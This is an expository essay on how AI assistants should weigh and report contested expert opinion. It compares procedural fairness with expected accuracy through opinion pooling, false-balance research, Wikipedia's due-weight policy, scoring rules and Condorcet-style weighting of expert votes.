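# Procedural fairness versus accuracy when AI assistants summarize contested expert opinion

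## What an AI assistant decides when it reports expert opinion

People ask AI assistants (chatbots, and search engines that answer in prose) about matters on which experts disagree. The assistant has to fit several opinions into a few sentences, so it must decide, openly or not, how much weight to give each one. It can aim at procedural fairness, which means representing the parties to the dispute fairly, whoever is right. Or it can aim at expected accuracy, which means giving the answer expected to be closest to the truth, given what is known at the time. The two aims often, but not always, lead to the same answer. The problem is older than AI, since juries and scientific panels face it too. It arises for contested empirical questions, which are questions that have a true answer but on which qualified experts still disagree.

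In an invented example, a user asks an assistant whether a certain treatment lowers mortality, and the assistant has the views of five specialists. Four say yes and one says no. Each also gives a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Their credences in "yes" are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1.

The yes-or-no verdicts leave out much of this. The specialist at 0.6 barely leans towards yes, and the dissenter, who puts the chance of "no" at 0.9, is surer than any of the other four. "Four out of five specialists say the treatment works" and "the specialists' average credence is 0.62" are both true, but the second would probably leave a reader much less confident in the treatment.

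### Three questions a user may be asking

Someone who asks "what do experts think about this treatment?" may want to know what the experts believe, what their opinions together support, or what the assistant itself concludes. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) start with a similar case, in which three epidemiologists are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. They point out that someone might combine the three figures to brief a policymaker, check the group's track record or update their own opinion, and that no single method suits every purpose.

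When the user wants to know what experts believe, fairness and accuracy hardly conflict. A report is descriptively accurate if it correctly states what the experts think, whether or not they are right. Suppose four of five specialists agree about whether a treatment works and one dissents. An assistant that leaves out the dissenter treats her unfairly and misdescribes the group. Writing "experts are evenly split" would be unfair to the other four and misstate the count. Anyone could check either report by asking the five specialists, without knowing whether the treatment works.

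Expert panels have made the same kind of mistake. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, argues that a group that publishes only its consensus, or only its majority view, can misstate what its members believe and conceal their reasons. In one of Dang's cases, the scientists behind the Fourth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left that contribution out. Their projection fell well below what observers later measured. Dang proposes publishing a minority report beside the majority's. Panels that have this option seldom use it. The consensus panels that the US National Institutes of Health ran from 1977 to 2013 delivered more than 160 reports and only three minority reports.

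Whether experts have reached a "consensus" is also part of this descriptive question. Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, sees no single correct numerical threshold for it. A split of 51% to 49% is only a majority, while requiring 100% would exclude the reported 97% agreement that humans are warming the climate. Dellsén also defines a "credence-consensus", which exists when a high enough proportion of a group have credences within a small margin of some number. Four of the five specialists are within 0.1 of 0.7, but with a margin of 0.05, no number is close enough to more than three of them. An assistant that writes "experts broadly agree" has therefore chosen a margin and a proportion, and assumed that five people can represent a field.

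### What the opinions together support

Procedural fairness and accuracy can conflict sharply here. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) survey the rules for combining several people's probabilities into one collective set, and they ask what justifies the result. A procedural justification requires the collective opinion to represent the individual ones fairly, while an epistemic justification requires it to reflect the relevant evidence or track the truth. They remark that when people differ in competence, the epistemic approach lets the more competent dominate, while the procedural approach might require equal weight for everyone.

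A weight is the share of influence that one source has on the summary, and the shares add up to 1. If each of the five specialists has a weight of 0.2, the result is the plain average, 0.62. Suppose the dissenter has a long record of being right about similar treatments and the others have poor records. If the assistant gives her a weight of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each, the result is 0.36. The answer changes from "probably yes" to "probably no", although no specialist has changed her mind and "four say yes, one says no" is still true.

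Competence is only one reason the opinions can support something other than their average. Dietrich and List describe a panel whose members all assign 0.9 to the same event. Each started from a much lower probability and raised it because of private evidence. The panel's combined evidence then supports a figure above 0.9, since each member has seen only part of it. In the invented example, if each specialist began at even odds and relied on evidence entirely separate from the others', multiplying their odds gives a probability of about 0.91, higher than any of the five believes. If they had all read the same trials, that calculation would count the same evidence five times.

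Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* (2021) argues that, for a layperson, a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence than unanimity. Complete agreement on a complex question suggests that the experts may have copied one another or fallen into groupthink. So when an assistant reports some dissent, readers may have reason to be more confident in the majority view, even though the reported level of agreement is lower.

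Equal weights alone do not show whether someone is aiming for fairness or accuracy. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, note that people adopt them for epistemic, procedural or pragmatic reasons, for instance because nobody can tell who the better judges are. Unequal weights can also have little to do with truth, as when a group defers to a member's rank. The two aims differ in the test a method must pass. In Martini and Sprenger's terms, a method passes a social test if everyone's opinion was duly taken into account and all members can accept the outcome. An epistemic test measures how well the method tracks the truth, so a "dictatorship" by one specialist could in principle pass if she were by far the most competent.

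A report's expected accuracy should be judged by what the assistant could know about the specialists when it wrote, not by how the treatment turns out. If the treatment works, the report of 0.62 will have been closer to the truth than the report of 0.36. That would not show that the second assistant weighted the specialists badly, just as one dry day does not show that a forecast of 70% rain was careless.

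When an assistant is asked for its own conclusion, it also has to weigh its own reading of the trials. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss the equal weight view, which the philosopher Adam Elga defended for people who disagree with an epistemic peer, someone they had considered just as likely to be right. On this view, each person who learns of the disagreement should think it 50% likely that they are the one who is correct. Whether an assistant is the peer of a specialist in mortality trials is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields. The assistant also risks counting the same evidence twice, because its own reading adds little that is new if the specialists formed their credences from the same trials.

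### Disputes of fact, disputes of value, and a mixed case

Whether a treatment lowers mortality is a question of fact, but whether a health service should pay for it, given what else the money could buy, is partly a question of value. A specialist's record of correct predictions can't settle that second question. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), an analysis of divergent historical narratives, similarly distinguishes disputes over whether a war was justified from contradictions over how many people died in it. If one source reports 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a model that averages them "fails both", whereas reporting the discrepancy keeps the dispute visible. The paper also warns against false balance, which means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

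The average of 8,250 is wrong as a description of the sources, since neither gives that figure. It might be a poor or passable estimate of the deaths, depending on how each side counted. Similarly, the 0.62 in the example is a bad answer to what the five specialists believe, since none of them holds that credence, but it is a possible answer to what their opinions support.

Some claims combine fact and value. *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, by Alexandrova, calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. One example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Psychologists variously define well-being as a favourable balance of emotions, satisfaction with one's life, or flourishing, and choosing among these definitions is partly a judgement about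 what makes a life go well. If specialists were asked whether a treatment improves patients' well-being, rather than whether it lowers mortality, two of them could read the same data, agree on every measurement and still give opposite answers. It would then be a mistake to weight their opinions by their track records, at least until someone had specified which definition to use.

Values can also enter through the standard of proof. Alexandrova describes the view that the gravity of the consequences should affect how much evidence people require. On this view, if a drug's suspected side effect is a heart attack, relatively little evidence may be enough to accept that the drug causes it. Yes-or-no verdicts can therefore reflect values even on a purely factual question. The specialist at 0.6 said yes, but a colleague with the same credence who wanted near certainty before endorsing a treatment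 might have said no. This is a good reason for an assistant to ask for credences where it can get them.

### Where an assistant sets weights without announcing them

Few assistants state how much weight they give each opinion, but they all assign weights, starting with retrieval, the search for sources. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on 11,000 real search queries. One of them, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini with web search, cited a median of three sources, and its hundred most-cited websites overlapped by only about a quarter with those of ordinary Google results. Three sources can easily misrepresent a contested question. If an assistant picks three of the five specialists at random, it misses the one dissenter two times in five. The other three times it includes her, and her view grows from a fifth of the opinions to a third. Careful wording later cannot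 correct this distortion if the assistant does not know whom it missed.

An assistant can also cite a source but leave out most of its content. Huang, Goyal and colleagues estimated how far each cited source supported the statements in the summary. They found that social media and forums scored 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited alongside them in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. A reader who sees the link may assume that the source shaped the answer more than it did. The researchers caution that their measure does not determine how much of a source the summary should have used, because a neglected forum post may have been redundant or bad. They also found that much of the apparent disadvantage of short sources depended on how they calculated the score.

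Evidence is mixed on whether the order of sources affects a summary. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash three news articles on abortion at a time, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, and tested 40 such sets in all six possible orders. The instructions asked for a neutral overview that fairly represented all sides. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, though the effect was modest and was not significant on measures of shared wording or factual consistency. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found no significant effect of position across 13 open models that summarised political news. Order may matter only for some models, and it is easy to test by shuffling the sources and running the request again.

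Readers can see how much weight a summary gives each view by how much space it gets, but there is more than one fair way to divide that space. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi score summaries both on whether each political side gets an equal share and on whether the shares match those in the source documents. In a ten-sentence summary of the five specialists, the dissenter would get five sentences under equal shares and two under shares that match the sources. An assistant that aimed only for accuracy might give her eight if her record were good enough.

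An assistant's choice of verbs can favor one side. "Four specialists found that the treatment works, while one claims it does not" keeps the count correct but implies that the four are right. Dropping the attribution goes further, because it presents an opinion as fact. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM about up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok in the United States, and found that the tools made this error. In one case, a senator's view from a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. The sample was only 40 responses on one topic, so it is better evidence of the type of error than of its frequency. Assistants can also drop qualifiers. In the *Answer Bubbles* comparison, tentative words such as "perhaps" were 40% rarer in GPT-4o-mini's answers with web search than in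 those without it, and 60% rarer in AI Overviews. Without qualifiers, readers can't distinguish an expert whose credence is 0.6 from one whose credence is 0.8, because the summary reports that each "says it works".

Developers can separate some of these decisions from the writing. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) compares models that combine conflicting opinions as they write with a system that combines the opinions first and uses a model only to put the result into words. Some strong models, including GPT-5, did reasonably well when they combined opinions as they wrote, but performance varied widely between models. It was much steadier with the separate step. Outsiders can also inspect that step, though someone still has to choose how to weight the opinions.

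Human pollsters already publish their rules for reporting expert opinion. The Clark Center Forum's *Methodology* describes two graphs for its polls of experts in economics and finance. One counts every panel member equally, and the other weights each answer by the panelist's stated confidence in the topic, from 1 to 10. If the dissenter among the five specialists had reported a confidence of 10 and the others 5 each, "no" would take up 20% of the first graph and 33% of the second. Even the unweighted graph involves a decision, because it includes panelists who did not answer in its total, while the weighted graph leaves them out. Stated confidence may be a poor guide to who is right, but readers who distrust it can use the unweighted graph.

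## Four meanings of fairness to the sides of a dispute

A summary can be fair to each expert, to each position, to the published literature, or to each side's arguments. These aims conflict even in the example with only five specialists.

Equal weight for each expert means that every verdict counts the same. Counted this way, the specialists are 4 to 1 in favour of the treatment.

Equal space for each position means that the assistant gives every position the same share of the summary, however many experts hold it. Journalists have often worked this way. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes the media scholar Robert Entman, who says that balance requires reporters to give both sides of a significant dispute "roughly equal attention".

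Due weight gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. The specialists' five verdicts do not determine that proportion, because the rule counts publications rather than people. If two of twenty reliable reviews of the treatment side with the dissenter, her view gets one sentence in ten. If she and her students had written ten of the twenty, her view would get five in ten.

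The strongest-case rule gives each side an equal chance to put its best argument, in a form its own supporters would accept, and as much space as that argument needs. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang et al., 2026) cites John Stuart Mill's advice to engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", although its own standard, maximum equal approval, is meant for questions of value. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger likewise defines neutrality as presenting each viewpoint sympathetically, asserting none of them and letting the reader decide. A dissenter might need only one sentence to say that the largest trial stopped early, which tends to exaggerate benefits, while the majority might need four to explain why the other trials make up for it. Equal space would force the assistant to pad the dissenter's argument or cut the majority's. Boykoff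 and Boykoff similarly argue that equal time favours views that are easy to understand, because new and complex ideas take longer to explain.

The strongest-case rule has an obvious gap. Someone who reads two good arguments learns nothing about how many specialists accept each.

### May's theorem and the case for counting experts equally

There is a mathematical argument for giving everyone an equal vote. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered rules for choosing between two options. Each person votes for "yes", votes for "no" or abstains, and for every possible set of votes the rule must return "yes", "no" or a tie. May proved that majority rule is the only such rule that meets three conditions:

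- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is "yes" or a tie, and one person moves towards "yes" while nobody else changes, the result is "yes". The same holds for "no".

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the numbers of "yes" and "no" votes can matter. When those numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that one extra "yes" vote makes the result "yes", and further "yes" votes keep it there. By neutrality, the same holds for "no".

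Dropping a condition allows other rules. Giving one person two votes violates anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for "yes" but not for "no" violates neutrality. A rule that declares a tie unless everyone agrees violates positive responsiveness.

Whether a summary of expert opinion should meet these conditions depends on what the user asked. If the user wants to know what the specialists believe, anonymity is right, because counting one of them twice would misstate how many hold each view. If the user wants the answer best supported by their opinions, anonymity would force the assistant to ignore any information it had about their track records.

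May's neutrality is narrower than the everyday idea, because it only rules out favouring an option as such. A report of what experts think should meet this condition, but an estimate of the truth doesn't have to. If the question is whether a treatment works, and nine in ten treatments of its kind have failed, "yes" should need more support than "no".

Positive responsiveness is the least suitable of the three. It lets a single vote break a tie, which is useful for a committee that must act, but a reader's impression of a field should hardly change when one expert in a hundred changes position. Even the milder requirement that more support for "yes" should never count against "yes" can fail. If Dellsén is right that unanimity can be weaker evidence than a consensus with a few dissenters, "yes" could become less credible when the last dissenters switch to it.

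Majority rule also gives the same result for 4 to 1 as for 3 to 2. So May's theorem supports counting the experts equally when the question is what they believe, but it gives an assistant no reason to report only the majority view. Giving each side equal space meets anonymity and neutrality but loses even more information, because the summary is split in half whether the experts divide 4 to 1, 3 to 2 or 1 to 4.

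### Who counts as an expert, and what counts as a side

May's theorem starts with a list of voters and two options. An assistant usually has to draw up both for itself.

Suppose the five specialists are cardiologists, and five statisticians who study clinical trials all say "no" because they think the evidence is too weak. Including the statisticians changes the count from 4 to 1 to 4 to 6. Both counts are correct, and the choice between them should depend on what the disagreement is about. Statisticians may be better at judging a flawed trial, while cardiologists may be better at judging whether the drug could plausibly affect the heart.

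The number of positions is equally a matter of judgment. One of the four specialists who said "yes" was much less sure than the other three, so an assistant could reasonably report three positions: confident that the treatment works, leaning that way, and confident that it doesn't. If each position gets equal space, the dissenter's share then drops from half to a third, although nobody has changed their mind. A side can also gain space by splitting. If the opponents of a treatment divide into those who think it useless and those who think it harmful, they get two thirds of the summary instead of half.

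Due weight moves these decisions to the choice of sources, because someone must decide which publications are reliable before anyone can measure a view's support in them. The strongest-case rule also requires a list of sides, and someone must judge which arguments are strongest.

Real polls of experts raise the same difficulty. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used four statements that a University of Chicago panel of economists had already voted on. These were the panel's answers, in percent:

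| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40 | 35 | 24 |
| Raising the federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38 | 27 | 36 |

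On automation, more economists were uncertain than disagreed, so a summary that quotes one supporter and one opponent would leave out the second-largest group. On taxi fares, the comment chosen to represent the economists who disagreed read, in part, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." That economist objected to equating efficiency with welfare, which is a dispute about the meaning of a value-laden term. An assistant that listed the comment as opposition to higher fares would misrepresent the economist's opinion, even though the economist did vote "disagree."

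### Four hard cases

Suppose one specialist in a thousand believes that the disease the treatment targets does not exist. Equal weight for each expert gives this fringe position no room in a ten-sentence summary, and due weight probably does the same. Equal space gives it half the summary. The strongest-case rule includes it along with every other fringe position, unless the assistant sets a minimum level of support, which requires counting experts again. Leaving the position out seems right when the user asks about the treatment, but if the user asks about the fringe theory itself, a good answer explains the theory and why nearly all specialists reject it.

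A view held only outside the discipline is harder to weigh, because a discipline can select for people who already accept its central claims. Nearly all professional astrologers believe in astrology, so a poll of them would find a consensus whether or not astrology works. Sanger makes a similar complaint in *Revive the original neutrality policy* about Wikipedia's article on Yahweh, which describes early Israelite religion as polytheistic. He objects that this is the view of secular professors of religion and that the article omits religious Bible scholars who disagree. Whether those scholars belong in the count depends partly on their reasons. If they dispute the dating of a text or the reading of an inscription, other historians can check their arguments. If they rely on revelation, they are using a method that historians do not accept, and the assistant can report the two groups separately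 because a single tally would hide that difference.

Counting works badly when a minority has new evidence. Suppose the dissenter ran a large trial that ended last week, and the other four experts have not seen the results. The count is still 4 to 1. Due weight may adjust even more slowly, since reviews and guidelines take months or years to incorporate a trial. Equal space would give her view more room, but it would do that even without the trial. The strongest-case rule handles this best, because the trial is her strongest argument. An assistant that counts can still say that four of the five opinions predate the trial.

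An industry with a stake in the dispute can also manufacture dissent. If five specialists all say a company's product is harmful and the company hires a sixth to deny it, equal space changes the report from unanimous to evenly divided. Under equal weight for each expert, the report becomes 5 to 1, and the company would need four more hires to reach parity. Manufactured dissent therefore gains most from equal space when the real agreement is strongest, because a single contrary voice adds little where experts are already split. Due weight is harder to exploit if the sources are well chosen, but a company can also pay for studies, and several papers built on the same data may look like independent support. The strongest-case rule offers little protection because a company can pay for a persuasive argument too.

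A hired expert's verdict is worthless as evidence if it would have been the same whatever the research found. Industry funding alone doesn't prove this, since a funded scientist may be sincere and may be right. An assistant can disclose the funding and check whether anyone without it holds the same view.

### The evidence on false balance

Equal space produces false balance when the evidence or the experts strongly favour one side. The best-known measurement is Boykoff and Boykoff's study of how the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 news stories and sampled roughly every sixth one, for a total of 636. They classified the coverage by how it treated the human contribution to warming and compared it with Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports.

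Boykoff and Boykoff's percentages on this point come from 340 newspaper articles. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained it. Another 35% presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution, an approach they considered closest to the science. A further 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution, and the remaining 6% presented it alone. In every year from 1990 onwards, the share of balanced articles differed significantly from what the scientific reports would support.

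The study also measured how newspapers covered proposals for action, and treated immediate, mandatory measures as the scientific consensus. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science was falsely balanced but objects that the study confused scientific findings with what ought to be done. The objection is sound, since scientists can agree on the cause of warming and still weigh the costs of a policy differently. But the objection does not affect the 53% figure, which concerns only the cause.

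That figure is also old. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspaper sources from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately, about 6% were falsely balanced and about 4% denied or played down the human role. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the later one covered other newspapers and included letters and editorials, but the difference is large. McAllister and colleagues note that people still cite the 2004 study as evidence of a current problem.

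Neither study measured what readers took from the articles. A common remedy, recommended in the BBC's and NPR's guidelines, is to quote both sides but also say where most experts stand. Koehler tested a generous version of this, in which readers saw the panel's exact percentages. He recruited 402 Americans online and showed each of them one of the four economic statements. Some saw only the percentages with it, while the others also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, each labelled as an example.

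Participants rated how much the economists agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen panelists shared an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. They could make all three judgments from the percentages alone. For the carbon tax, for example, the percentages imply a chance of about 87% that two panelists gave the same answer. Yet when Koehler combined the three measures, people who had read the comments perceived clearly less agreement on the two statements that most economists accepted. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on those statements to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on the two divisive statements.

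When the prediction about 20 more economists was analyzed alone, the effect was not statistically significant, perhaps because people could answer that question almost directly from the table. In three similar experiments, participants estimated a review website's scores for ten unnamed films, five that critics had largely praised and five with mixed reviews. Adding the most positive and most negative excerpts made people distinguish less sharply between the two groups, but the difference could be slight. In the first experiment, people who saw the excerpts gave the praised films an average estimate of 88.4 out of 100, compared with 90.0 from those who saw only the tally. The reduction in how sharply people distinguished the groups was largest, at 0.59 standard deviations, in the experiment that made them rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score, and about 0.3 in the other two.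 Koehler suggests that the effect might be stronger in ordinary reading, where a vivid quotation gets more attention than a number in the background.

Koehler's participants had little personal stake in the topics, so the results may not apply to people with firm opinions on climate change or vaccines. The experiments also don't show that a tally is useless, because every participant saw one. Later research on climate coverage, described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, found that a statement stressing the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to people who denied climate change. Stating the consensus seems to help but not fully undo the effect of pairing one expert from each side. Koehler proposes testing comments in proportion to the experts' numbers. For the five specialists, that would mean four comments in favour and one against.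 An assistant could easily write these, but they would take up most of a short answer.

### Wikipedia's rule and the charge of orthodoxy

Wikipedia has the most developed version of due weight. Its policy requires articles to represent all significant views that reliable sources have published "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias." Editors weight each view by its prominence in those sources, not by its popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors. The rule applies to length, level of detail, placement of text and choice of images. Editors generally leave out the views of tiny minorities, except in articles about those views. When reputable sources of roughly equal prominence contradict one another, editors should describe both positions.

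An editor can follow this rule without deciding who is right, which is much of its appeal for a project written by volunteers. The rule requires editors to describe the literature accurately. It excludes even a theory that an editor can prove, if no reliable source has discussed it yet.

The proportional wording developed over time. Sanger quotes his own draft from January 2002, which told editors to represent all sides fairly and never to imply that any one side was correct. Editors began to discourage "undue weight" for discredited ideas in 2005, and by 2011 the policy included a BBC quotation on false balance, according to the Washington Examiner's critical account, *What happened to Wikipedia’s neutrality?* (2026). Sanger recently tried to recruit supporters to change the rules on representing viewpoints. The attempt failed, and Wikipedia banned him for how he went about it, not for drafting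 the proposal, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). Others want to extend the policy, and Risker's *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (2026) presents a proposed standard version for small and young Wikipedias, where policy has lagged behind.

Sanger mainly objects that proportional rules entrench an orthodoxy that may be wrong. He argues that well-informed people disagree about which views are "significant" and which sources are "reliable", so a policy that settles those questions in advance already favors one side. *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, makes the related point that there are always different ways to represent a topic and that Wikipedia's definition of neutrality is not the only valid one.

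One of Sanger's examples is the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. By his account, editors spent the first few years of the pandemic either refusing to mention a laboratory leak or calling it a conspiracy theory, although scientists were seriously discussing it by 2021. In June 2025 the article on the virus's origin still said that evidence did not support the idea. If Sanger is right that mainstream scientists had come to see a leak as highly plausible, the due-weight rule required a different article, and the editors either misapplied the rule or were slow to update. The example is then weaker evidence against the rule than he suggests. It does show how hard it can be to change an early judgement about which views are respectable.

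The objection is stronger when editors apply the rule perfectly and the reliable sources are wrong. A correct minority then gets little space because it has little published support. If researchers and funders learn about the field from such summaries, fewer of them may test the minority's view, which may keep its published support low. Sanger gives examples of bias but does not measure this effect, and there is little other evidence. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) notes how rarely scholars have rigorously studied the neutrality policy and its use.

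Equal space would be a remedy with a serious drawback. Suppose expert majorities are right in nine disputes out of ten. Due weight gives the most space to the wrong answer in one dispute out of ten, and nobody knows in advance which one. Equal space would help the correct minority in that dispute, but in the other nine it would make readers doubt a correct majority. Equal space looks better in fields where majorities have often been wrong, or where dissent harms careers and the published record understates it.

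Sanger wants articles to avoid taking sides on contentious topics even when one side dominates academia. But he accepts that an encyclopedia cannot represent every view, because "there are many cranks in the world", so his alternative also requires someone to decide who the cranks are. An assistant can make that decision less damaging by attributing the majority view to the experts who hold it instead of stating it as fact, and by including a sentence on the evidence for the best-supported dissent. For the treatment, that would mean reporting the split of 4 to 1 and then explaining what the dissenter thinks is wrong with the trials.

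## Weighting experts for accuracy when their reliability is known

To weight experts for accuracy, an assistant needs a measure of accuracy and some idea of how often each expert is right. Good track records are rare, but an assistant that had them could work out exactly what to do, and the answer is often surprising. The calculations below use only the five specialists' verdicts, four "yes" and one "no", not their credences.

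### Scoring a probability

A reported probability of 0.62 can't be marked right or wrong the way a "yes" can. The most common way to score it is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Lower scores are better. If the treatment works, a report of 0.62 scores 0.14 and a report of 0.36 scores 0.41. If it doesn't work, they score 0.38 and 0.13 respectively.

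Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a specialist's credence is p but she reports x. Her expected score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when x = p and positive otherwise. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The unsquared difference is not proper. A specialist with a credence of 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6, but only 0.40 for claiming to be certain.

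The same equation gives how much bad weights worsen an assistant's expected score. If the available evidence supports a probability of 0.36 and the assistant reports 0.62, the score worsens by 0.26², or about 0.07. Nobody could detect that difference from a single treatment, so testing an assistant's weights takes many questions with known answers.

Other proper scoring rules treat extreme probabilities differently. The logarithmic score's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one assistant gives a side effect a 1% probability, another gives it 0.1%, and the patient then suffers it. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice between the two rules as a value judgement about which differences in probability matter. For rare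 but deadly side effects, the logarithmic score seems the better choice.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest theorem about the accuracy of groups in 1785. In it, an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Everyone has the same hit rate, or probability of voting for the correct answer, and it is above 0.5. The votes are independent, so whether one person is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If the hit rate is below 0.5, that probability falls toward 0 instead. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) also assumes that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes.

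If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three people is right 64.8% of the time, of five people 68.3%, and of 101 people about 98%. More accurate voters need a much smaller group to reach that level. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) point out in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that if each person is right 80% of the time, thirteen people are enough to pass 99%.

Adding two people to a group shows why size helps. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them vote against its majority. If both are right, they correct a wrong decision, and if both are wrong, they spoil a right one. The ratio of corrected to spoiled decisions is p/(1 − p), where p is each person's hit rate. At a hit rate of 0.6 the ratio is 1.5, so the newcomers help on balance.

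The theorem gives the share of majorities that are right over many questions, but a user who already has a tally wants to know how likely that particular majority is to be right. When all hit rates are equal and both answers start out equally likely, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin, so only the margin matters. For the five specialists, who have hit rates of 0.6 and split 4 to 1, the margin is 3 and the odds are 1.5³, or 3.375 to 1, which is a probability of 0.77. A vote of 52 to 49 has the same margin and therefore gives the same probability, even though "80% of specialists agree" sounds far more convincing than "51% of specialists agree".

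### The best weight for a yes-or-no verdict

Real experts are not equally reliable. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman worked out how to weight their verdicts when those verdicts are independent. Each expert's weight should be proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the expert is right, as a proportion. A review by Grofman, Owen and Feld traces versions of the result to 1961 work on building reliable computers from unreliable parts.

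The weight follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an expert's hit rate is p whichever answer is true. If the treatment works, the expert says "yes" with probability p, and if it doesn't, with probability 1 − p. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment works by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same number. If the experts' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, the assistant can multiply all these factors together:

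odds of "yes" = prior odds × (product of p/(1 − p) over the "yes" votes) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over the "no" votes).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each "yes" adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the total and each "no" subtracts it. With even prior odds, "yes" is more probable when the total is positive. No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every possible set of votes.

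In natural logarithms, an expert with a hit rate of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.41, and one with a hit rate of 0.9 gets 2.20. (Shapley and Grofman's printed weights are in base 10, although they label them as natural logarithms. The base doesn't affect which side wins.) An expert with a hit rate of 0.5 gets no weight, because their answers are no more accurate than a coin flip. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, because an answer from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer.

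If the dissenter has a hit rate of 0.9 and the other four have 0.6, the four "yes" votes multiply the odds of "yes" by 1.5⁴, or about 5.06, and her "no" divides them by 9. The odds come to 0.5625, which is a probability of 0.36, so the best-supported answer is "no", which four of the five specialists reject. (An earlier weighted average of their credences also came to 0.36, by coincidence.) The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.575 for her and about 0.106 for each of the others.

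How much the weights improve accuracy depends on the panel. The table gives the percentage of questions that each method would get right, before anyone has seen the votes:

| Hit rates of the five specialists | Best single specialist | Simple majority | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 90.0 | 78.6 | 90.0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 92.7 |
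| 0.68, 0.66, 0.64, 0.62, 0.60 | 68.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

On the second panel, the optimal rule always gives the best specialist's answer, because her weight exceeds the combined weight of the other four. Their votes still matter to a reader who wants a probability. The probability that she is right rises from 0.9 to 0.98 if all four agree with her and falls to 0.64 if all four disagree. Counting their votes improves the expected Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084.

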